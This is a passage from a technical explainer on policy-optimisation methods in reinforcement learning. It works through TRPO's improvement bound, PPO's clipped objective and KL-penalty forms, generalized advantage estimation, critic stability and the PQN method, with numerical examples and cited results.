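In the proof, both policies run with the same random numbers, so they choose different actions with probability at most α in each state. The surrogate already accounts for the first time they differ, so its error comes from runs in which they differ at least twice, which is why the bound on the error is proportional to α². Summed over time, the error is at most 4εγα² / (1 − γ)², and α² is at most the largest KL divergence between the policies in any state.

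The right-hand side of the bound equals the old return at the old policy. If the advantages are exact, choosing the policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore never lowers the return.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600. If the new policy differs from the old one in a share α of its choices, the surrogate can rise by at most 2α / (1 − γ) = 200α, while the penalty is at least 39,600α². The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.5%. The largest gain it can guarantee is 0.25, at α = 0.25%, whereas a policy with an advantage of 1 at every step would gain 100.

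*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version with a 2 in place of the 4. This would double the permitted change to about 1% of choices, which is still very small.

### What TRPO does instead

Schulman and colleagues' practical algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence over the visited states below δ, which was 0.01 in all their experiments. If a KL divergence of 0.01 occurred in the worst state, the theoretical penalty would be 396, while the surrogate could rise by at most 14. They used a limit because they found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably.

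Each TRPO update has four steps.

1. The current policy collects a batch, and the program estimates the advantages.
2. The program computes the surrogate's gradient, g. It approximates the KL divergence of a parameter change Δ as ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. There is no first-order term because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing changes.
3. It solves Fx = g. The direction x gives the largest increase in the surrogate for a given KL divergence.
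4. It multiplies x by √(2δ / xᵀFx), the largest step that the approximation allows. A line search then shrinks the step until the measured KL divergence is within the limit and the surrogate has improved.

For the motor command, F is 1 divided by the variance, so the mean can move by √(2 × 0.01) = 0.14 standard deviations, which is 0.14 if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.007 if it is 0.05. OpenAI's documentation page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* notes that policies typically become less random during training. An ordinary parameter step would then change behaviour more and more, while TRPO's steps shrink with the standard deviation.

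The can-collecting robot shows why the line search is necessary. At θ = 6, F is only 0.0025, so the formula allows θ to move by 2.85. If the gradient points towards waiting, θ falls to 3.15 and the true KL divergence is 0.032, three times the limit. Reducing the step by a fifth twice brings the divergence down to 0.008, below the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, TRPO occasionally took steps that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

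Solving Fx = g directly would take a lot of computation. The policy that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games had only 33,500 parameters, but its F has more than a billion entries. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of F with vectors, not the whole matrix. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten products were enough, and using a tenth of the batch for them made their total computation about equal to that of one gradient.

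In the delivery example, a limit of 0.01 would stop the update at about 6% of its full size, and the return would rise from 1.10 to 1.12. Without this limit, the line search would have accepted the full update, because the surrogate keeps rising up to that size.

appliedAI's *Natural, Trust Region and Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that classical trust-region methods also compare the predicted improvement with the actual one, reject a step if the actual improvement is too small, and shrink or enlarge the region for the next step. TRPO only checks the surrogate, so it can accept an update that lowers the true return.

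### How much of the guarantee survives

TRPO limits only the average KL divergence, so the policy can still change a lot in rarely visited states, which the bound does not allow. Schulman and colleagues also tried limiting the largest KL divergence on a cart-pole balancing task, the only task where this was computationally feasible. Learning was somewhat slower, but the results were otherwise similar. Their theory also assumes exact advantages, while TRPO estimates them from samples.

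Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that uses the average divergence, as TRPO does. If the update solves TRPO's problem exactly, the return can fall by at most:

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

In this formula, ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula allows the return to fall by up to 1,400. Like Gu and colleagues' bound, this guarantee therefore rules nothing out if no return can exceed 100. Steady improvement is no longer guaranteed, but the worst case shrinks with δ, and small enough steps in the right direction still help.

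Even that requires the return to have a slope. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) argue that in many control tasks it may not have one, because tiny differences in a robot's movement grow exponentially over time. They estimate that the change in return scales with the parameter change raised to the power −log γ / λ, where γ is the discount factor and λ is the growth rate. If differences grow by about 10% per step and γ = 0.99, the power is about 0.1, and making the parameter step a thousand times smaller might only halve the change in return.

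TRPO nevertheless worked well in practice. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, with five runs per method. The natural policy gradient, which uses the same direction x but a fixed step size, never learned to hop or walk forward, even with the best of several step sizes. This is good evidence that limiting each update helps, since the two methods are otherwise nearly the same. On seven Atari games, TRPO's results were mixed. It roughly matched DQN on Pong but scored at most 34 on Breakout, compared with DQN's 168. Each result came from a single run.

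A strict limit may be unnecessary, however. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) took several ordinary gradient steps on the surrogate minus a KL penalty, with no line search, and did as well as TRPO or better on a number of control tasks. The penalty still discouraged large changes, so the result is not evidence against keeping policies close.

Wang, Zhang and Gao doubt that TRPO succeeds mainly because it keeps each new policy close to the old one. They point out that TRPO takes the largest step its limit allows, although the theory favours tiny ones, and that it trains its critic more than the basic policy-gradient method does. Popular implementations make between 5 and 80 critic updates per batch, while the basic method makes one. When Wang and his colleagues gave the basic method more critic updates, it matched or beat PPO on standard control tasks.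 Better advantage estimates could therefore explain part of the success that researchers have credited to trust regions.

### What TRPO costs

TRPO used a lot of data. Schulman and colleagues trained the hopper and the walker for 200 updates each, with a million simulation steps per update, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues trained TD3 for a million steps in total. Batches can be smaller, and OpenAI's implementation uses 4,000 steps by default, but TRPO still makes only one policy update per batch.

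TRPO is also complicated, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) notes that it doesn't work with dropout or with networks that share parameters between the policy and the critic. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, so evaluating the same policy twice can give different probabilities, which probably interferes with measuring a KL divergence as small as 0.01. With shared parameters, training the critic also changes the policy. TRPO updates the critic separately, outside the line search, so its KL limit doesn't cover that change.

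Dropping the limit and taking many ordinary gradient steps on the surrogate would be simpler. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tried this on seven simulated control tasks, and it failed so badly on HalfCheetah that its average score across the seven was below that of a random policy. They wanted TRPO's reliability with ordinary gradient steps, so they changed the surrogate itself.

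## How does PPO's clipped objective limit an update?

PPO's clipped objective removes the gradient from a sampled action once the action's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. The objective doesn't prevent larger changes, and the gradient returns if the probability moves the wrong way.

### What PPO's authors wanted

For their 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues wanted a method that had TRPO's reliability, used ordinary gradient steps, and could train for several epochs (passes over the data) on each batch. With the basic policy-gradient objective, taking many steps on the same batch often made the updates destructively large.

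In its announcement of PPO, OpenAI also compared it with ACER, which limits its updates too but is far more complicated and did only slightly better on Atari.

Schulman and colleagues mention Q-learning only briefly, and they don't discuss diverging value estimates or the deadly triad. They write that Q-learning with function approximation "fails on many simple problems" and is poorly understood. In a footnote, they explain that by simple problems they mean continuous control benchmarks. DQN works well on Atari games, which have discrete actions, but nobody had shown that it worked well on those benchmarks. Both the remark and the footnote are in the last revision of the paper, posted on 28 August 2017.

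### The six cases

The clipped objective is:

L = average of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the probability ratio, A is the estimated advantage of the sampled action, and the average runs over the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the clip range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.5. The table shows what one sample of that action contributes if its advantage is +1 or −1 and the new policy takes it with probability 0.35, 0.55 or 0.7.

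| Advantage | New probability | r | r × A | Clipped ratio × A | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | lowers the probability |
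| −1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.4 | lowers the probability |

If the action is good, the objective increases with its probability up to 0.6, then stays level. If the action is bad, the objective increases as its probability falls to 0.4, then stays level.

The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. This can easily happen because all samples share one network, so a step that suits one minibatch can change the probabilities of actions in another. In the first row, a good action has become less likely. The clipped term equals 0.8 for every ratio below 0.8, so on its own it would provide no gradient to correct the mistake. The unclipped term is lower, so the minimum selects it, and its gradient raises the probability again. In the last row, a bad action has become more likely. The minimum again selects the unclipped term, and its gradient lowers the probability.

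As a result, only one edge of the clip range matters for each sample. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, proves that the objective simplifies to min(r × A, A + ε|A|). With ε = 0.2, this caps r × A at 1.2A when the advantage is positive and at 0.8A when it is negative.

The clipping range is relative to the old probability. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, the gain for an action with an old probability of 0.01 stops growing once the new probability reaches 0.012. For an action with an old probability of 0.9, the ratio can't exceed 1.11, so it never reaches the upper limit.

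### Why the clip range isn't a hard limit

The clip works as intended for the can-collecting robot, which starts by searching half the time, with advantages of +0.75 for searching and −0.75 for waiting. With a step size of 0.1, 11 gradient steps on the clipped objective raise the probability of searching to just over 0.6 and lower the probability of waiting to just under 0.4. Both kinds of sample are then outside the clip range, so the policy stops changing. Without the clip, 80 steps on the same batch would raise the probability of searching to about 0.89.

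With a step size of 4, however, the first step alone takes the probability to 0.82. The clip can't prevent this, because every ratio equals 1 before the first step, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. It doesn't reverse the step either, because the ratios are now 1.64 for searching and 0.36 for waiting, and both kinds of sample have zero gradient.

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2021) therefore adjusts the learning rate during training, lowering it when the policy has moved further than the clip range implies and raising it when the policy has moved much less. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* recommends a simpler safeguard, stopping gradient steps on a batch when the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold.

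The clip also acts on each sampled action separately, although the probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose a policy takes a good action with probability 0.1 and a poor one with probability 0.9, and their advantages are +0.9 and −0.1. Samples of the good action stop contributing to the gradient when its probability reaches 0.12, but samples of the poor action keep contributing until its probability falls to 0.72. By then the good action has probability 0.28, so its ratio is 2.8.

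The result also depends on the critic in a way that the ordinary policy gradient doesn't. If the critic undervalues the state by 0.2, the advantage estimates become +1.1 and +0.1. Once the good action's probability reaches 0.12, only samples of the poor action still contribute, and they now push the poor action's probability up. The good action's probability therefore stays at 0.12 instead of rising to 0.28. The unclipped surrogate has the same gradient in both cases, because a constant added to every advantage in a state averages out. Liu points out that clipping breaks this property, since it treats positive and negative advantages differently.

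Noise in the advantage estimates can make the objective fall, rather than stay flat, once the ratio passes the edge of the clipping range. Suppose the range ends at 1.2 and the estimates for one action in one state are +3 and −1 equally often. Above 1.2, the +3 samples contribute no gradient, but the −1 samples still push the probability down, so the objective is highest at exactly 1.2. If every estimate were +1, which is the same average, the objective would be equally high at any ratio from 1.2 upwards.

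### What the objective is a lower bound on

Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound. It is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate objective because each sample contributes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, but it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true return.

The delivery robot example from the TRPO discussion illustrates the difference. The update makes the robot take the bridge more often and cross it fast more often. The table shows how each quantity changes as the robot applies more of the update, with ε = 0.2.

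| Share of the update | Surrogate | Clipped objective | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 10% | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| 20% | +0.10 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| 50% | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.35 |
| 100% | +0.50 | −0.26 | −1.90 |

The clipped objective is highest at 2.5% of the update, where the robot's chance of taking the bridge reaches 12%. Gradient steps along this path would stop near there, before the real return starts to fall. But the clipped objective underestimates the loss from the full update, predicting 0.26 when the actual loss is 1.90, because, like the surrogate, it uses the old policy's state visits.

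Schulman and colleagues plotted the same kind of path for the first PPO update on Hopper. The clipped objective peaked at the updated policy, whose KL divergence from the initial policy was about 0.02, and then declined, while the unclipped surrogate kept rising.

Queeney and colleagues use a version of TRPO's bound on the true return in which the penalty for changing the policy grows with the total variation distance, the smallest share of decisions on which two policies must differ. They prove that the average distance over the old policy's states equals half the average of |r − 1|. If the clip kept |r − 1| at or below 0.2 for every sample, this average distance would be at most 0.1. They call the clip a heuristic for controlling the penalty, one that works only if the learning rate is small enough.

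In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.1 is still about 20 times the largest change for which the bound can guarantee an improvement. PPO's objective leaves the penalty out.

### The algorithm

PPO repeats four steps until training ends.

1. Several actors, which are copies of the current policy, each run for a fixed number of steps in their own copy of the environment. The segments can be much shorter than a full run of the task.
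2. The program estimates the advantage of every action in the batch and computes a target value for every state.
3. It shuffles the batch, splits it into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. It repeats this for several epochs.
4. It discards the batch, and the updated policy collects the next one.

Schulman and colleagues used the following settings for their simulated robots and for Atari.

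| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps per batch | 2,048 | 1,024 (8 actors × 128) |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 256 |
| Epochs | 10 | 3 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 320 | 12 |
| ε | 0.2 | 0.1, falling to 0 during training |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00025, falling to 0 during training |

In a run of a million steps with the robot settings, PPO takes about 156,000 gradient steps.

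If the policy and the critic share parameters, as in the Atari experiments, one objective has to train both:

total = clipped objective − c₁ × (V(s) − target)² + c₂ × entropy

The second term is the value loss, which trains the critic. The third is an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration. For Atari, c₁ was 1 and c₂ was 0.01. On the simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for the policy and the critic and left out the entropy bonus.

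### Generalized advantage estimation

To balance errors in the critic against noise in the observed rewards, PPO uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. For step t of a segment that ends at step T, the estimate is:

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + … + (γλ)^(T−t−1) δ(T−1)

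Each δ is a TD error, reward + γ V(next state) − V(state), and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The PPO paper misprints the last exponent as T − t + 1.

The formula is a weighted average of estimates of different lengths. The shortest uses one real reward and then the critic's value, the next uses two real rewards and then the critic's value, and so on. GAE gives each estimate λ times the weight of the one before it, and most of the terms cancel. At λ = 0, only the first TD error remains. At λ = 1, the estimate is the sum of the discounted rewards in the segment, plus the critic's discounted value for the last state, minus the critic's value for the first.

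The can-collecting robot, with γ = 0.5, shows the effect of λ. In one segment, it searches and collects 2 cans while the battery drops to low, recharges, then searches again and collects 2 more while the battery stays high. The table shows the estimated advantage of the first search with the correct critic and with one that values the low state at 3 instead of 1.

| λ | Correct critic | Critic wrong about the low state |
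|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With λ = 0, the critic's error of 2 shifts the estimate by 1. With λ = 0.95, it shifts the estimate by only 0.05, because the second TD error contains the same mistake with the opposite sign and almost cancels it. The true advantage is 0.75, and this segment happens to give exactly that value at λ = 1. In other segments, the estimate would vary with the random outcomes of every later step, so high values of λ give noisier estimates.

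Schulman, Moritz and colleagues found that the best λ was usually well below the best γ. They suggest this is because λ biases the estimate only if the critic is wrong, while discounting biases it even with a perfect critic if the goal is the undiscounted total reward.

Cutting the segment off changes the weights near its end because the longest available estimate receives all the weight that would have gone to longer ones, as Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*. With λ = 0.95, the three estimates available three steps before the end have weights of 5%, 4.75% and 90.25%. They rescaled these weights to 35%, 33% and 32%, which relies more on the critic but reduces noise. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task in which the last moments matter most, PPO learned substantially faster when the weights were rescaled according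 to where each run ended, averaged over 20 random seeds. Rescaling to a fixed limit of 1,000 steps made little difference.

### What researchers have proved about PPO

Döring and colleagues describe PPO's connection to TRPO as heuristic and analyse PPO as a policy-gradient method that reuses data. The first gradient step on each batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step. Later steps use the old policy's states and advantages, which introduces a gradient error that grows at most in proportion to how far the parameters have moved. The extra steps need no new data, so they can speed up learning if the learning rate is well below its best value.

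The convergence proof assumes well-behaved advantage estimates and a simpler clip than PPO's. The simpler clip drops every sample outside the range, including those that PPO keeps because the policy has moved the wrong way. The paper describes the constants in its bounds as huge and meant for structural understanding.

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, treat each sample as a classification problem. The sign of the advantage is the label, meaning that the action's probability should go up or down, and the size of the advantage is the sample's weight. The clipped objective then has the same gradient as minus the following loss:

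|A| × max( 0, ε − sign(A) × (r − 1) )

PPO's clipped objective is a weighted hinge loss, a standard classifier loss that ignores examples already classified correctly by a sufficient margin. Here the margin is the clip range ε, and each sample's weight is the size of its advantage. When the critic gets the sign of an advantage wrong, the advantage is usually close to zero, so the sample has little weight. Huang and colleagues prove that a variant of PPO converges to the best policy, and that the clip range changes the speed of convergence only by a constant factor. Unlike ordinary PPO, the variant first computes improved action probabilities directly and then fits the policy network to them.

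Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse the policy, the critic, the clip and the repeated epochs together in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They assume that every update stays within a KL limit, that the policy gives every relevant action at least a minimum probability, and that the critic can represent the true values. These assumptions exclude much of what could go wrong in practice, and Su and colleagues note that their guarantees don't cover unrestricted neural networks. A narrower clip discards more of the gradient, so the clipping error in their bound grows as ε shrinks. This error is proportional to the KL limit and to (1 + 1/ε)², which makes it more than three times as large at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 0.2 for the same KL limit.

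### The KL penalty and the 2017 comparison

PPO has a second form, which OpenAI had published before the clip. It subtracts a penalty from the surrogate:

L = average of ( r × A − β × KL divergence from the old policy )

Schulman and colleagues found that no single value of β worked well across different problems, or even throughout training on one problem, so the adaptive version changes β after each batch. With a target KL divergence of 0.01, it halves β if the measured divergence is below about 0.0067 and doubles β if it is above 0.015. Occasionally an update still ends far from the target, but β adjusts quickly.

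"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares the objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million steps per run. It scales the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, and averages them over the 21 runs.

| Objective | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clip or penalty | | −0.39 |
| Clip | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
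| Clip | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 10 | 0.69 |

Every version with a clip or a penalty scored at least 0.62, while the version with neither scored −0.39. This difference is good evidence that PPO needs some limit on its updates when it trains on the same batch for ten epochs. The average of −0.39 makes the version without a limit look worse than it was on most tasks, because the failure on HalfCheetah dominates the average. If the other six tasks averaged 0.5, for example, the HalfCheetah score would have to be about −5.7.

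The evidence that clipping is better than a penalty is much weaker. The best clip setting beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but the paper gives no error bars for these averages and used only three seeds per task. Schulman and colleagues also chose the best settings from the same runs they used to compare the methods. The clip with ε = 0.3 scored lower than the best version of either penalty. All seven tasks were simulated physics problems, and the policy in each was a normal distribution over motor commands.

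### Rewriting the clip as a KL-type term

Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that the clip and the KL penalty are more closely related than this comparison suggests. On data from the old policy, the KL divergence is the average of log π_old − log π_new. Penalising it with coefficient β therefore adds β × log π_new to each sample's contribution, plus a constant. Colletti and Holzinger give each sample its own coefficient:

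contribution = r × A + β × log π_new

β = −r × A if the clip would remove the sample's gradient, and 0 otherwise

The gradient of r × A is r × A times the gradient of log π_new. Adding −r × A times the gradient of log π_new cancels it, so every sample has the same gradient as under the clip. This holds wherever the policy has moved, except exactly at the edges of the clip range, where the clipped objective has a kink. The program recomputes β at every step and treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient, so the two objectives have equal gradients but not equal values.

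In both earlier examples, the term that the clip adds to r × A only cancels its gradient and doesn't pull the policy back towards the old one. Colletti and Holzinger call the clip a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample, but a KL penalty needs a positive coefficient, and this one is negative for good actions. It is −1.4 for the action with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.4, and +0.7 for the bad action with a ratio of 0.7.

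An ordinary KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the old one. If the coin-flipping robot's probability of searching has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, the penalty contributes a gradient of −0.2β with respect to θ, which lowers the probability, whereas the clip's gradient there is zero.

Colletti and Holzinger trained four versions of PPO with five random seeds each. The clipped objective and the rewritten version had identical average returns on all seven tasks, as expected if their gradients are the same. For the five simulated robots, the table compares the clipped objective with ordinary KL penalties, which use one coefficient for the whole batch.

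| Task | Clip | Fixed KL penalty | Adaptive KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,193 | 16 | 159 |
| Humanoid | 660 | 342 | 553 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,955 | 2,111 | 2,207 |
| Hopper | 2,598 | 2,616 | 2,236 |
| Walker2d | 3,717 | 3,995 | 3,639 |

The clip did much better than the penalties on Ant and somewhat better on Humanoid. On the other three robots and two simpler tasks, the differences were within the variation between seeds. Colletti and Holzinger argue that a single penalty coefficient large enough to restrain the few samples with extreme ratios also restricts all the others. This is plausible, but they tuned the penalties on only three tasks, not including Ant or Humanoid, so a different coefficient might have narrowed the gap on both.

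## Which part of PPO avoids the instability of off-policy value learning?

PPO avoids most of the instability of off-policy value learning because of how it trains its critic. It collects fresh data for every round of training, builds its value targets from many real rewards, and keeps those targets fixed while the critic learns them. The clip applies only to the policy's objective, so it helps the critic indirectly.

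### PPO's critic and the deadly triad

PPO keeps the first ingredient of the triad, function approximation, because its critic is a neural network. It also bootstraps. Implementations usually set the critic's target for a state to the GAE advantage estimate plus the critic's old value, so the target blends many lengths in the same way. In a long segment, the critic's own estimates have a total weight in the target of:

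γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the value estimates of later states have a total weight of 0.83 in the target, compared with 0.99 in a one-step target. The next state's estimate has a weight of only 0.05, and about half of the total weight falls on states more than 11 steps ahead.

A weight of 0.83 is still large, but errors shrink much faster than at 0.99. Suppose the critic overestimates every state by 50 and then fits its targets exactly in each round. After ten rounds, the error is still about 45 with one-step targets but only about 8 with PPO's targets. In the two-state example, the one-step target was 1.8w, and updating only the first state made the weight w diverge. With λ = 0.95, the target is 0.39w, so w shrinks even when only the first state is updated.

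Longer targets also made soft divergence much rarer in the Atari runs of van Hasselt and colleagues, and they can make the final estimates more accurate. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter version of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 paper, proves that on-policy TD with a linear model converges to an error of at most (1 − λγ) / (1 − γ) times the smallest error the model could achieve. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 for one-step targets (λ = 0) and about 6 for λ = 0.95.

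The third ingredient, off-policy data, is almost absent from PPO. If DQN makes one update for every four actions, a buffer of a million transitions contains data up to 250,000 gradient steps old. PPO's data are never more than 320 gradient steps old with the 2017 robot settings, or 12 with the Atari settings. During the repeated epochs, the policy moves away from the one that collected the batch, so the data become slightly off-policy for the policy updates, but the critic is still learning the old policy's values from the old policy's data.

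PPO also takes no maximum over actions in its value targets, and its policy doesn't follow the critic's gradient towards untried actions. If the critic overvalues a state, the policy may start to visit it more often, but the next batch then contains real rewards from that state, which correct the estimate. With a replay buffer, an overestimated action may never appear in the data, so its estimate may go uncorrected.

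Finally, Schulman and colleagues compute the advantage estimates once per batch, before the first epoch. If the program also computes the value targets then, the critic trains by ordinary regression on fixed numbers, so raising one estimate can't raise its own target until the next batch. Like DQN's target network, this only delays the feedback. Whether errors grow or shrink from batch to batch depends on the data and on how much weight the targets give to the critic's estimates.

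### What the clip does for the critic

The 2017 objective trains the critic with a separate squared-error loss that contains no probability ratio. If the policy and critic are separate networks, removing the clip doesn't change the critic's gradient on a given batch. With shared parameters, the clip affects the features the critic uses, but it doesn't limit the value estimates. Some implementations add a second clip that limits how far the critic's estimates can move, but it isn't part of the 2017 objective.

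Each policy update leaves the critic's estimates out of date, and the clip helps the critic indirectly by limiting how much. In the can-collecting example, the clipped update raises the true value of a high battery from 2 to 2.26, while 80 gradient steps without the clip raise it to 2.96. A critic that had learned the old value perfectly would start the next batch off by 0.26 with the clip and 0.96 without it.

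Su and colleagues describe the critic's task as tracking a moving target. In their analysis, the critic's errors affect the policy update with the same weight as above, about 0.83 for long runs, and have no effect at λ = 1. Their bound also has a term for the policy drifting away from its data. For runs of 1,000 steps and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, this term is about 30 times the term for the gradient that clipping discards. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual errors may have a different ratio. Both terms shrink if the policy moves less per batch.

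| Feature of PPO | Effect on runaway value estimates | Effect on oversized policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data for every batch | Main protection: real rewards correct the states that the policy visits | Gives a correct starting gradient, but doesn't limit the steps that follow |
| Multi-step targets (GAE) | Reduce the weight of the critic's own errors | Make the advantages less biased, but don't limit the step |
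| Targets fixed for each batch | Delay feedback between estimates and targets | None |
| Clipped objective | Indirect: keeps the critic's values from going out of date too quickly | Main protection |

PPO without a clip or penalty failed on HalfCheetah even though it used fresh data and the same critic loss, which shows why unstable value learning and oversized policy updates need different remedies. Schulman and colleagues didn't report its value estimates, so the critic may have failed too, but the oversized updates are enough to explain the result.

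### On-policy learning that still diverges

On-policy data guarantee convergence only for linear models. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's nonlinear counterexample has three states in a ring and no rewards, so the true values are all zero. In the version in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021), the program stays in its state or moves to the next with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. With simpler constants than the paper's, the three estimates depend on one parameter, θ, as follows:

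V(s) = e^(0.1θ) × cos(0.866θ + φ(s))

The angles φ(s) are 0°, 120° and 240°. The estimates are like the heights of three evenly spaced points on the rim of a wheel that turns and grows as θ increases, with its radius roughly doubling each full turn. The table shows the one-step TD update at θ = 0.

| State | Estimate | Target | Error | Slope | Error × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.225 | −0.775 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
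| 2 | −0.5 | −0.45 | 0.05 | −0.80 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.225 | 0.725 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The average of the last column is +0.13, so θ rises. The model can easily raise the third estimate by turning the wheel, but it can lower the first only by turning the wheel backwards, which shrinks it. The same thing happens at every angle, so the estimates grow forever, even though the program updates each state as often as it visits it.

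Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, showed that such models exist for most environments in which some transitions are more common in one direction than in the other. They call the construction somewhat pathological, and found that smooth networks with ReLU-like activations behave better. Scaling down all the weights of such a network shrinks all its estimates together, which isn't possible with the wheel. They proved that the estimates keep returning to a bounded region, whose size is at most 100 if rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99. The estimates could still grow large between returns, and the proof covers only average updates with infinitely small steps.

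Longer targets help here too. Brandfonbrener and Bruna found that the spiral example converges with three-step targets. In the wheel version, λ = 0.95, PPO's usual setting, changes the average update at θ = 0 from +0.13 to −0.04, so the wheel shrinks. PPO would therefore avoid this failure, though the setting gives no general guarantee.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) replaces PPO's critic updates with a gradient-TD method because of these risks. The resulting algorithm clearly beat PPO on two simulated robot tasks and matched it on two others. PPO's ordinary critic can therefore be improved on some tasks, but the gains don't show that it was diverging.

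### Q-learning without a replay buffer

If fresh data and good targets account for most of the critic's stability, Q-learning should also become more stable with them, without any clip. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, tested such a method, the Parallelised Q-Network (PQN). They began by splitting the condition for stable TD learning into two parts, which for a single parameter are:

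off-policy part = average of (γ × slope at next state × slope at current state − slope at current state²)

nonlinear part = average of (TD error × curvature of the estimate)

Learning is stable if the sum of the two parts is negative for every value of the parameter. On-policy data make the first part negative but don't control the second. For the wheel at θ = 0, the first part is −0.29 and the second is +0.32, so the sum is positive.

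Layer normalisation limits both parts. It bounds the length of the last hidden layer's activations for any input, which limits the slope at the next state even if that state is rare in the data. In a wide enough network, the curvature also becomes negligible. Gallici and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network with layer normalisation and a small penalty on large weights converges even with off-policy data. The proof assumes bounded weights and doesn't guarantee accurate values. On Baird's counterexample, normalisation provided most of the stabilising effect, and the penalty alone made little difference.

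On Atari, PQN works as follows.

1. The program plays 128 copies of a game for 32 steps each, choosing the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random actions.
2. It computes multi-step Q-learning targets for all 4,096 transitions, with λ = 0.65.
3. It takes 64 gradient steps on the batch, in two epochs, and then discards the data.

The parallel games supply varied samples, which is one purpose of the replay buffer in DQN. PQN has no target network, but it computes the targets before the gradient steps, so they stay fixed for the batch, as in PPO. PQN is still off-policy because it learns the values of the best actions while taking some random ones. At the start of training, all its actions are random.

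Gallici and colleagues compared PQN with PPO and with Rainbow, a DQN variant that uses replay and combines several improvements. Human performance is set to 100, and each score uses results from ten games to estimate the median over 57.

| Method | Frames | Hours per game | Gradient steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 million | 2.5 | 780,000 | 165 |
| PQN | 200 million | 1 | 780,000 | 191 |
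| PQN | 400 million | 2 | 1.4 million | 243 |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 100 | 12.5 million | 239 |

PQN needed twice as many frames to match Rainbow, and 800 million frames to beat it in a stricter version of the Atari tests. PQN did poorly on games that are hard to explore, scoring 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. These results come from three seeds per game. On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, PQN with a recurrent network reached 16% of the maximum score and PPO reached 15.3%, averaged over ten seeds.

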